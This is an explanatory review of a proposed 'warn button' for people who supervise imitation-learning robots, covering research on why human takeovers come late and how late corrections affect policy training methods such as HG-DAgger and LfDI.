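# Warn buttons for people who supervise robots: signalling trouble before a failure is beyond repair

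## What is a warn button, and what problem is it for?

A warn button is a proposed control for people who supervise robots. The supervisor presses it when a run begins to look wrong. The robot keeps moving, but the warning lets a correction start earlier if one turns out to be needed. The proposal mainly concerns robots that learn their movements from people. These robots fail in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and their trainers use the corrections to teach them further.

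Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug from a table to a shelf. The arm runs a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next action. A supervisor sits nearby with a hand controller that can stop or steer the arm. The gripper closes on the rim of the mug instead of its body, and the mug begins to slip as the arm rises. The supervisor notices, waits a moment in case the grip holds, then squeezes the trigger to take over. By the time the arm starts to follow the controller, the mug has fallen to the floor and broken.

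Five moments in this run are worth naming. The error begins when the gripper closes on the rim. The supervisor notices when the mug slips, and acts by squeezing the trigger. Control changes hands when the arm stops following the policy and starts following the controller. The point of no return is the moment after which neither the robot nor the supervisor can complete the task without a reset, which here means clearing up, fetching another mug and putting the arm back at the start. In this run, it comes as the mug leaves the gripper, after the supervisor has noticed and before control has changed hands. In a luckier run, it comes later or not at all.

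Intervention delay is the time between the start of the robot's error and the supervisor's intervention, meaning any act that stops, overrides or corrects the running policy. Here it runs from the bad grip to the squeeze of the trigger. Part of it passed before the supervisor saw anything wrong, and the rest while the supervisor waited. The handover then takes more time. In *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots with human help, the handover includes a pause while the operator prepares to control the robot's whole body. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a bounded handover delay among the requirements for a takeover.

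It can be hard to tell exactly when an error starts. Annotators for *FailPoint-X* (2026), a collection of robot failures and human takeovers, mark each failure as an interval rather than a single video frame. When a robot is stuck or going in circles, they flag that no single frame shows the failure and place the interval near the start of a stretch of at least two seconds without progress. Any figure for intervention delay is therefore somewhat imprecise.

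Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the task as much as the robot. The arm can pick up a sponge that slips from the gripper onto the table, but a dropped mug breaks. Nor can the arm put back spilled coffee or retrieve a can that has rolled out of reach. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) uses "point of no return" slightly differently, for the moment at which a human expert decides to step in, when the policy would fail if left alone but a person can still rescue the run. Here, the phrase means the point after which a person can't rescue the run either.

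### How robots learn by copying, and why they drift

The simplest form of imitation learning, called behavioural cloning, trains a robot to copy a person. The person steers the robot through the task while a computer records, many times a second, what the robot sensed and what the person did next. Training then adjusts the robot's policy until its actions at those recorded moments match the person's as closely as possible, usually by minimising the squared difference between them.

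The recordings cover only the situations that a competent person gets into. A small error by the policy puts the robot slightly outside them, where the policy has less data to guide it and is more likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator visited. If every error stayed isolated, we would expect Tε mistakes per run. But a single error can lead to unfamiliar situations where the policy errs at every remaining step, and nearly T steps may remain. Such an error can occur with probability ε at each of the T steps and lead to up to T mistakes, so the bound on expected mistakes is T²ε.

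A 30-second task at 20 decisions a second involves 600 decisions. If the robot gets one in a thousand wrong, it would average 0.6 mistakes per run if no mistake led to another, while the upper bound is 360. Errors do grow this way in some constructed problems, but they may not in a typical robot.

Ross and colleagues also showed the effect in two video games. In a racing game whose track floats in space, training on more laps from the human driver did not reduce how often the kart fell off. The laps were nearly all alike, so they contained almost nothing about getting back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, because no demonstration had started from that position.

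Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round, the policy learns to copy the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the current policy runs, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in every state it visited. The policy then retrains on all the old and new examples together, so its training data includes the states it actually reaches. In the racing game, after 15 rounds of about a thousand examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

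DAgger's mathematical guarantee is weaker when the expert cannot correct a mistake, such as a broken mug. The learned policy's extra cost, compared with the expert's, grows roughly as uTε, where ε now measures errors on the policy's own runs and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T, the length of the task. If one wrong action breaks the mug, the expert can do nothing to fix it in the remaining steps, so u grows with T and the bound again grows as T squared.

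### From labelling to taking over

DAgger works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that a person would have to label 600 states for every run of the 30-second task above, guessing the exact arm movement for each. The person also never sees what the suggested movement would have done. A variant of DAgger lets the expert drive some of the time, by tossing a weighted coin at each step to decide whose action the robot carries out, but to a human driver this can feel like a lag in the controls.

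In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the supervisor decides when to take control. "HG" stands for human-gated. The policy drives until the supervisor judges the situation unsafe, and the supervisor then has sole control until the vehicle is safe again. Only the supervisor's actions from that stretch, called corrective demonstrations, enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The supervisor turned the steering wheel to take control and pressed a button to give it back. Over five obstacle layouts, the policy trained by copying had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues call the on-vehicle data too limited for firm statistical conclusions, but HG-DAgger also did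 better in their simulator runs.

Both methods are now dated, but human-gated correction remains a standard way to train robots and has moved from driving to robot arms. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) had an arm scoop rice from one bowl to another for 45 seconds and weighed the rice it moved, with ten trials per policy. A policy trained on forty full demonstrations moved 19.8 grams on average. One trained on twenty full demonstrations and twenty takeovers moved 35.4 grams, with a third less recording time. At sixty demonstrations, the averages were 41.0 grams without takeovers and 49.2 grams with them, a small difference given how widely the trials varied. Later work is also stricter about what a correction should contain. In *RaC* (2025), the operator first returns the robot to a region covered in its training,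 then corrects the failed step.

*HG-DAgger* notes in a footnote that its method does not suit settings where the human expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations", and the supervisor with the mug is in such a setting.

### Stop, pause, takeover, alarm, warning

The controls that supervisors already have differ from a warn button mainly in what happens to the robot's motion.

| Control | Who starts it | What the robot does | Who steers next |
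|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Supervisor | Halts, and the run ends | Nobody, until a restart |
| Pause | Supervisor | Halts and keeps its place in the task | The policy, on resuming |
| Takeover | Supervisor | Follows the supervisor's movements | The supervisor, until handing back |
| Robot's alarm | Software | Calls the supervisor, often after halting | The supervisor, if they agree |
| Warn button | Supervisor | Keeps moving under its policy | The policy, unless the supervisor intervenes |

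An emergency stop is meant to prevent harm, whether or not the robot finishes its task. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which dancers moved alongside robot arms while an operator kept her hand over a red button. When the end of one arm came close to a dancer's thigh, she pressed the button and then apologised. The international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes stops that cut the power at once, stops that bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power, and stops that leave the power on. *Physical AI* notes that even stopping can be dangerous, since a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

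A stop also carries little information about its cause. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (2026) describes three robots that a person might stop: one about to hit a wall, one on a wrong path but in no danger, and one that is stuck. The same press could mean any of the three, and some supervisors would press for only one or two of them. A bare warn button would have the same ambiguity.

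Pausing a robot is gentler than an emergency stop. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the automated process can resume afterwards. His example is a self-parking car that the driver halts until a group of small children has passed, after which it continues parking. Commercial robot arms have a similar function. Doosan Robotics' manual page *function of operator intervention* describes how an incoming signal pauses the arm, which the operator may then guide by hand.

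Herrmann's driver can also take the wheel, which makes the intervention a takeover. On robot arms, the supervisor can now often take over by pressing one trigger. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), pressing the trigger first aligns the hand controller with the arm's current position so that the arm does not jump. Taking over such a system requires little physical effort, but the supervisor must still be ready to control the arm immediately and know where to move it.

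Herrmann describes one option that comes closer to a warning. The driver lets the car keep parking itself, without stopping, but tells it to turn farther from a tree for this manoeuvre only. But the driver has to know which setting to change, whereas someone pressing a warn button only has to suspect that something is wrong.

Some systems send the signal the other way, from the robot to the person. Ablett and colleagues built a failure detector, software that estimates during a run whether the robot is failing or about to fail. When it predicts a failure, it halts the arm and prompts the person to confirm or reject the prediction. Such systems are called robot-gated because software decides when to call the person. *AutoIntervene* (2026) is a current example, in which software also returns control to the policy once the robot is back in a familiar state. A warn button would be for cases where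 the person notices trouble before any detector does. The robot should not stop when it receives the warning, but designers have several options for how else it should respond.

### Two claims to test

The case for a warn button is that people act too late and that a signal which does not stop the robot would help.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) treats late intervention as a problem in its own right and attributes it to distraction, growing trust in the policy, and supervisors waiting to see whether the robot recovers by itself. Some training methods already allow for this delay. *ValueFormer* (2026), for example, places the trouble 1.5 seconds before the recorded takeover.

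The claim about the signal is a proposal, and its parts have been studied more than the whole. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a human-pressed warn button under that name. The closest precedent is *An Attention Transfer Model for Human-Assisted Failure Avoidance in Robot Manipulations* (2020), where a person watches the robot and warns it aloud of abnormal behaviour before a failure happens. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found people in four roles, none of which was warning without taking over: comparing runs, scoring them, intervening in them, and checking simulated ones.

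Lateness alone also doesn't show that the button would help, because nobody can press it before noticing something. If most of the delay passes while the mug still looks fine to the supervisor, a warn button saves no time, and a better display or a failure detector would be more useful. By contrast, one participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) could see that the robot was stuck against a wall but deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. In a delay like this, a supervisor could plausibly press a warn button earlier than they would take over, because the press interrupts nothing.

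## How late do people step in, and why?

People often intervene late in the robot's attempt, but how late depends on the task and on who is watching. Three recent studies recorded when people chose to act, though each measured timing differently. None counted the interventions that came after the failure was beyond repair, so the studies show more about how long people wait than about how often waiting ruins the task.

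### When people stepped in

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people from a university community. Each person spent an hour beside a robot arm that made 64 attempts to put shapes into holes of the matching colour. They could push the gripper somewhere else at any time. The researchers planned the arm's movements in advance, and some ended at the wrong hole or slightly off target.

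The study measured how much of its planned movement the robot arm had completed when the person first stepped in. Many people waited until the movement was nearly complete. The earliest cut-off in the analysis is for corrections made by the 70% mark, because earlier corrections made up only 6.5% of the data.

A correction near the end of the movement could still work because the arm was holding the shape. People usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole, which suggests that most late corrections did work. Some errors would also have been hard to spot sooner, because an arm heading for a point just beside a hole moves almost exactly like one heading for the hole until the last few centimetres.

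The participant who gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds was in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study in which 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. When they thought it needed help, they placed a waypoint on its map for it to drive to, which ended the run. Everyone saw the same recording up to that moment. The researchers compared each person's timing with a reference moment, when the robot had been stuck at a planned trouble spot for ten seconds. So the scenario designers also gave the robot some time to free itself before they considered help due.

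The eleven novices stepped in earliest, and their timing varied least. The eleven intermediate and five experienced participants waited until closer to the planned failure. The significance test appears to treat each person's four runs as coming from four different people, so the difference between groups is less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

Waiting didn't seem to do any harm. The researchers let the simulation run on from each waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel the robot explored. It explored more with help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone, while help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. The experienced participants also aimed their waypoints better, so we can't credit their results to timing alone.

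Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, looked at what the robot was doing just before people took over. Eight people who were familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, over 24 training runs and about 2,000 attempts. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate V\*(s), the value of each state s. The value is high when a good policy could finish the task from that state in few steps. Progress over the last k steps is then

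V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}),

where s_t is the current state and s_{t−k} is the state k steps earlier. People tended to take over after the value had levelled off or fallen. The robot's single action at the moment of takeover, judged on its own, was about as good as its actions at other times.

People were thus responding to a stretch without progress, which takes a while to recognise, so anyone who waits for one will step in some time after the error began. Wang and colleagues also concluded in 2026 that the decision depends on the robot's recent movements as well as its current position. Their model predicted when people would correct the arm better from several features of its movement over time than from the movement's efficiency alone. The predictions mostly improved when the researchers removed the distance to the goal from the model, so people may pay more attention to whether the arm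 is moving as they expect than to how little time is left.

The instructions may explain part of the pattern in *Q-OIL*, since the researchers asked people to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Progress also leaves much of the timing unexplained. On data set aside for testing, a rule that predicted an intervention whenever progress fell below a threshold caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on the quality of single actions caught 45%, and 11% of its predictions were right.

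### A rule for the decision

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, proposed a formula for when a person takes over. It assumes that people step in when the action they would take looks better than the one they expect from the robot, by more than the cost of intervening:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

- *s* is the current state, such as the positions of the arm and the objects.
- *a* is the action that the person would take if they had control.
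- *Q(s, a)* is the value of that action, meaning the total reward to expect from then on.
- *a′* is the action that the person thinks the robot will take. They have to guess, because they must decide before they see it.
- *E[Q(s, a′)]* is the average value of the robot's possible actions, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.
- *c* is the cost of intervening, which is higher when taking over requires more effort.
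- *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. It gives 50% when the advantage of the person's action exactly equals the cost.

Suppose someone values their own next move at 9 and the robot's expected move at 7. If the cost c is 3, it exceeds the advantage of 2 by 1, and the chance that they step in at that moment is Φ(−1), or 16%. If c is 1, the chance is Φ(1), or 84%. The full model averages this probability over the actions the person might choose.

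The formula also accounts for the stakes. Korkmaz and Bıyık imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the robot's expected action could have a much worse result.

To test the model, Korkmaz and Bıyık asked ten people to supervise a real robot arm as it tried to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. They could take over with a game controller. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or a guess that nobody would ever intervene. But the researchers adjusted c for each task instead of measuring it, so the study doesn't show how much sooner people would act if intervening were easier.

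The formula uses only the current state, so, as Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge, it doesn't account for people who let the robot fail in a recoverable way before they take control. The formula also assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately. People may misjudge their own actions too. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimate that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

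A warn button would presumably have a much smaller c than a takeover, since the person presses once and doesn't have to steer. The formula doesn't cover a press directly, because it compares two ways of moving the robot and a press is neither, but it still helps sort the causes of delay. A signal that takes little effort could help when someone sees some reason to act but not enough to justify a takeover, though it can't help when they see no reason at all.

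### Missing the error, or waiting it out

Some people never notice the error. In one of the simulated tunnels, the robot ran without serious trouble until near the end, when it turned into a long passage it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. A warn button would not have helped the rest. In a questionnaire afterwards, most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and this preference was strongest among novices.

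Other people see the error and hope that the robot will recover. Zhu and colleagues saw this happen in their own experiments.

One novice in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* said that the robot hadn't moved for some time and that they could have intervened sooner. An experienced participant regretted not waiting longer, thinking the robot would probably have returned to the most efficient task by itself. Both could have pressed a warn button while deciding whether to intervene, though the experienced participant's warning might well have been a false alarm.

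### Trust in the robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether people watch a robot less critically as it improves, using the same shape-placing task with 60 people. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. The researchers expected people to trust the more competent robot, correct it later and miss more of its mistakes.

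They found roughly the reverse. People were more sensitive to poor behaviour by the competent robot, at least when its movements weren't designed to mislead, and they corrected it more often when it needed no correction. They were more likely to withhold needed corrections from the incompetent robot. Perhaps an odd movement stands out more when the robot usually gets things right, or perhaps people grew tired of correcting a robot that kept failing.

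The robot's competence stayed the same throughout the session, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after months with a robot that keeps improving. The experienced operators in the tunnel simulations, some of whom had used the simulator for years, did give the robot more time. They may have trusted it more, or had a better idea of what it could recover from.

If misplaced trust does cause delays, a warn button would do little to reduce them, because someone who wrongly believes the robot is doing fine has no more reason to press a button than to take over.

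### Reaction time and effort

People need time to act even after they decide to. Experiments with automated cars focus on this part of the delay. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied 466 takeovers by 57 people in a driving simulator. The drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself along a motorway with a 100 km/h speed limit. Seven seconds before it would have hit a crash scene, the car beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The researchers had told the drivers to respond immediately.

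Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster. The quality of their takeovers depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver could handle and what the situation demanded. A fast response can still be a poor one, since a driver who brakes hard without looking may endanger the car behind.

These results only partly apply to people who supervise robots. In the simulator, the car asked drivers to take over, and the study excluded any takeover that began before that request. A robot's supervisor has to notice the trouble and decide whether it justifies a takeover, so drivers' reaction times leave out much of the supervisor's delay.

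A warn button might let a person prepare to take control while the robot keeps moving, which could improve the takeover if one is needed. It wouldn't make people react faster, since pressing it probably takes about as long as squeezing a takeover trigger.

Effort is a more promising target, because steering a robot well is hard. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the task still needed after each action a person took, and how many it would have needed after the best available action. The first number was on average 3.2 times the second during interventions, and 1.9 times during full demonstrations. In 30% of interventions, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took over.

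Physical effort can also affect when people step in. In the 2025 experiment, Wang and colleagues found that when people guided the arm by hand, more effortful corrections tended to be more precise. People may therefore need a stronger reason to begin a precise correction.

People who know that taking over is demanding and might make things worse have good reason to hold back. Pressing a warn button doesn't require steering, so it avoids the risk of steering badly. People would plausibly press it sooner than they would take over, but only an experiment that changed the effort and kept everything else the same could show how much sooner.

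### Different stopping points

People also differ in how much risk they will accept before they step in. *Somatic Safety* describes this in detail, although it covers only a few people and the robots weren't running learned policies. A dancer guided one robot arm by hand. A second arm copied its movements while another dancer improvised beside it. People with emergency stop buttons watched both arms.

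During one dance, the robot arm swung down and lightly touched the back of a dancer crouching beneath it. The operator of the stop button tensed her shoulders and looked distressed, but she didn't press the button, though her hand was over it. She said afterwards that she had felt uncomfortable and nearly stopped the robot, but trusted the dancer to know what they were doing.

People were visibly uneasy for about ten seconds before an emergency stop halted a robot arm near a dancer's thigh. The arm was replaying a recording from the other robot by mistake. The operator shifted her gaze to follow the end of the arm. The dancer, who was resting nearby, drew in both arms and glanced at her, while the person at the computer made a worried noise and stood up. Nobody spoke, and the operator pressed the stop button about nine seconds after the dancer's glance.

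Several people had sensed trouble before the stop, and a warn button would have let them signal it without ending the session. Fear of spoiling the session affected the operator, who said she worried about shutting down the robot while a dancer was having a great time.

A warn button wouldn't remove the differences between people. In the discussion afterwards, one member of the group said the three people involved would all have "different stopping points". They would presumably have different warning points too, so a press from a nervous supervisor would be weaker evidence of trouble than one from a supervisor who rarely worries.

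### Why some people step in early

Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that methods that learn from corrections usually assume people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake. If that were generally true, late intervention would be a minor problem. Some evidence shows people acting early enough, or even too early. Novices in the tunnels stepped in sooner than experienced operators, and people often corrected the competent arm when it would have succeeded without them. Most of the late corrections to the shape-placing arm also seem to have come in time.

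The novices were also confident in their interventions. Among participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8, and the intermediate group 4.2. Yet the robot explored no more with the novices' help than without it. Acting early helps only if the person has correctly judged that something is wrong and knows what to do about it.

Studies may disagree partly because the consequences of waiting differed. A robot stuck in a tunnel loses time, but its supervisor can still step in ten seconds later. The shape-placing arm could still reach the right hole until it let go of the shape. Participants in that study had also been promised a bonus that depended on the number of successful placements, so they had no reason to correct the arm early if a late correction would work just as well.

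The controls also differed. To help the robot in the tunnel, participants had to choose a place for it to go, so they needed at least a rough plan before acting. They could also intervene only once per run, which might have encouraged them to save their help for a serious problem. With the shape-placing arm, participants could take hold of the gripper and push, and the researchers had told them to step in whenever and however they saw fit.

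Most of the long waits in these studies come from tasks where waiting did little harm. Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula predicts that people would wait less when the robot is holding something fragile, so someone watching a robot carry a mug may not wait as long as someone watching one sit in a tunnel. If so, a warn button would save the least time in the tasks where a late intervention does the most damage. But high stakes may not be enough to make people act early, since the operator in the dance workshop hesitated even after the arm had touched someone.

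## What does a late correction cost a robot that learns from it?

A late correction can still save the run, as most of those in the shape-placing study apparently did, but it may not teach the robot to avoid the original mistake. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the recording starts beside the tree and shows how to get away from it. The robot learns to avoid crashing into trees but may not learn to stay on its path.

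HG-DAgger leaves the drift towards the tree out of the training data because the robot was still steering itself. After retraining, the robot may drift the same way and need rescuing again, until someone takes over early enough to show how to correct the first small deviation. After some failures, a person can hardly provide a rescue to record. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that even a human operator finds the task difficult once a mug has fallen on its side.

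Zhu and colleagues' results went against the idea that late corrections might also have a benefit. The possible benefit was that the robot reaches bad situations a prompt supervisor would have prevented, so the corrections cover a wider range of states.

### The same amount of data, collected later

Zhu and colleagues' most direct test used Humanoid, a standard simulated body with many joints that has to move without falling over. It is too hard for a person to steer, so a program with its own expert policy supervised it. The program took over when the robot's recent actions had differed too much from the expert's. Raising the allowed error delayed the takeover. They collected datasets of equal size with low, average and high delay, and trained a policy on each with HG-DAgger.

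| Delay in the dataset | Reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

The ± figures are one standard deviation. Terminations measure how often runs ended early, though the paper gives no unit for them. With high delay, the reward was about 20% lower than with low delay, and terminations were about three times as high. The robot with late corrections had at least as much data to learn from, so the difference must come from what the data contained.

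The experiment measured delay by accumulated error, not time, so it doesn't show how much a second of delay harms the robot's learning. A program with a fixed tolerance also behaves differently from a person who is distracted or waiting to see what happens.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, found in tests on simulated robot arms that a takeover can also come too early. In one task, the arm had to open a drawer, then pick up an object and put it down, but the object lay in an unfamiliar pose. A program acting as the expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task. The researchers then trained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the program had taken over immediately, and in 78% when it had waited until step 80. An expert who takes over at the start spends much of the recording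 on opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

This fits the humanoid result, though the two may seem to conflict. Even the quickest supervisor of the humanoid waited for some error, whereas the immediate takeovers in the drawer task came before the robot had done anything wrong. Both results suggest that the most useful recording begins around the point where the robot can no longer do the task by itself.

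Zhao and colleagues also tried a rule, as a stand-in for a human supervisor, that took over only once the robot had met a set criterion for failure. They compared training on these late takeovers with training on complete expert demonstrations containing the same number of actions. The policy trained on late takeovers did worse in 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. In one cube-stacking task, it succeeded 29% of the time, against 49% with complete demonstrations. Only 24% of the expert's actions in the late takeovers dealt with the part of the task that the robot needed to learn, against 49% in the complete demonstrations.

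A late human supervisor may not do as badly as that rule. In one test, a physical robot had to plug a cable into a board at an unfamiliar position. Corrections from human-gated training worked better than complete demonstrations, but worse than takeovers that software had timed to come earlier. In the late takeovers, the expert first had to realign the connector after a failed attempt, which used up part of the recording. The comparison used 30 trials per method, from sequences that the researchers selected.

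### Working out where the mistake began

If supervisors will be late anyway, a training method could try to learn from the steps before the takeover. But a longer delay leaves more steps between the error and the takeover, and most of them may have been fine. Zhu and colleagues tried treating all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, and it worked poorly.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), estimates how much each action contributed to the trouble. It starts from a model of when an expert steps in. The expert intervenes at step t if

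Σ c\*(s_i, a_i) > α, summed over the steps i from t − w to t.

- *s_i* and *a_i* are the state and the robot's action at step i.
- *c\** is the cost that the expert would privately assign to that action, meaning how bad it is.
- *w* is the number of past steps that the expert takes into account.
- *α* is the intervention threshold, or how much accumulated error the expert tolerates.

Suppose a car drifts in its lane at a cost of 0.1 per step, and w is 30. An attentive expert with a threshold of 1 takes over at the eleventh step, and a distracted one with a threshold of 2.5 takes over at the twenty-sixth. An expert with a threshold of 4 never reacts to this drift, because the total cost in the window never exceeds 3.1, but would react at once to a single error with a cost above 4.

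Nobody can observe c\* or α directly, so Zhu and colleagues asked their experts after each intervention how far things had gone. People are poor at giving exact numbers, so there were only four grades:

1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a significant mistake that would cause a crash within ten steps, slowed down substantially, or missed a clear chance to finish the task.
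3. It was in a critical state, and only an immediate intervention could save the run.
4. It had already crashed, or the expert had taken control but could not save the run.

Grade 4 covers interventions after the point of no return. The experts could also have given the grades after all the data had been collected.

LfDI uses the grades to compare a segment that ended in an intervention, σ_i, with one that did not, σ_j, each w steps long. It assumes that σ_i had the higher total cost if its grade was at least as high as the grade that applied to σ_j. The condition matters because an inattentive expert may let a bad stretch pass, so a segment without an intervention is good evidence of safe driving only if the expert would have reacted to less trouble.

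A neural network then learns a cost function c that agrees with these comparisons as often as possible. If C_i and C_j are the total costs that it gives to the two segments, the probability that σ_i was the worse one is

P(σ_i > σ_j) = e^{C_i} / (e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}).

With totals of 3 and 1, this comes to 88%. Training minimises −ln P for the ordering that the grades imply, so the penalty grows as the network gives that ordering a lower probability. Individual steps don't need labels. An action that often occurs before interventions and rarely in quiet segments ends up with a high cost, but an ordinary action that happens to precede an intervention need not.

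Comparisons alone leave the costs too loosely defined. Zhu and colleagues therefore also took actions from the expert's own driving, added random noise ε, and trained the network to predict the size of the noise as the cost:

L_expert = (c(s, a\* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²,

where a\* is the expert's action. An action that matches the expert's should therefore cost nothing, and a bigger departure should cost more. The full loss for the cost function is β times the comparison loss, plus L_expert, plus a penalty on large network weights. The number β sets how much the comparisons count.

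The last step retrains the policy π from scratch to minimise

L_π = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a\*‖² + λ‖θ‖².

The first term is the learned cost of what the policy would do, and it applies in every recorded state. The second is the usual imitation error and applies only where an expert acted. The third discourages large values in the policy's parameters θ, with λ setting its weight. Ordinary HG-DAgger has only the second term, so in the tree example its training ignores the drift. LfDI also penalises the steering that led to the drift, although nobody showed the robot what to do there.

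### Results with human experts

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human experts in a two-dimensional traffic simulator, where the only controls are acceleration and steering. In Highway, the car had to travel as far as it could in 500 steps. In Roundabout, it had to enter the roundabout and leave by the right exit, and in Intersection it had to turn left across traffic. A run ended if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

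| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance | 509.5 | 927.7 |
| Highway | Termination rate | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Roundabout | Completion rate | 0.612 | 0.722 |
| Roundabout | Termination rate | 0.362 | 0.236 |
| Intersection | Completion rate | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Intersection | Termination rate | 0.449 | 0.399 |

LfDI's gain on Highway was large. Expert Intervention Learning, an older method that assumes people intervene promptly, drove faster there, but every run ended in termination. LfDI also beat a method that asked people to compare pairs of driving segments. That method received at least as many comparisons as LfDI received interventions, so LfDI's advantage doesn't come simply from asking people for more judgements.

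Part of the Highway gain comes from extra data. LfDI also trained on runs that nobody supervised, with every termination automatically graded 4. Without those runs, its termination rate was 0.50, still far below HG-DAgger's. Highway also had over 2,200 interventions, more than any other task, because the early policies drove badly.

On Intersection, LfDI terminated less often but completed the task no more often. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulator limited every method, since the other cars sometimes crashed into each other and blocked the road, so even an expert couldn't always get through.

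These experiments show that LfDI handles late human corrections better than HG-DAgger does, but they don't compare late human corrections with prompt ones. Some of the delays arose by themselves, and others were deliberate. Before each run, the researchers gave the expert a target grade, which they raised as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. The experiments all took place in simulation, and nobody has yet tried LfDI on a physical robot.

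The humanoid results show roughly how much a better training method can make up for late corrections. With 150 high-delay interventions, LfDI earned a reward of 3863 and HG-DAgger earned 3344. HG-DAgger earned 4165 with low-delay data. LfDI therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between HG-DAgger's two scores, though the scores vary enough to make that fraction uncertain. Earlier corrections would still have been better, if the supervisor could have given them.

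### Would a live warning give better labels?

LfDI depends on the quality of the grades. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on Highway with the target grades instead of those the experts had given, the distance fell from 928.2 to 705.7 and the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. LfDI still did better than HG-DAgger, but it lost much of its advantage.

When a supervisor presses a warn button at the first sign of trouble, the button records the time, which could plausibly be more accurate than a judgement made afterwards. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. They assumed that experts generally know in hindsight how late they were. Their test with worse labels doesn't measure the accuracy of hindsight either, because the target grades existed before the run began.

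People who judge recordings disagree about timing. For *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for programs that generate videos of robots, two annotators independently marked events in each of 914 clips. The average overlap between matching events, meaning the time both annotators marked divided by the time either marked, was 0.61. Two ten-second intervals overlap by that much when one is shifted by about 2.4 seconds. Agreement on severity was 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it fell to 0.46 for clips longer than 80 seconds. But these annotators were judging someone else's recordings, while LfDI's experts graded interventions they had just made.

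Live reports come late by an unknown amount. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had people work with a robot arm that made planned errors, such as picking up the wrong pipe. When the robot relied on people to report errors aloud, the reports came an average of 11.2 seconds after the error in an assembly task and 6.7 seconds after it in a packing task. A dedicated supervisor with a button would probably respond sooner, though still some time after the error. Pressing a button is quicker than composing a sentence, and the people in the assembly task were busy building a bench.

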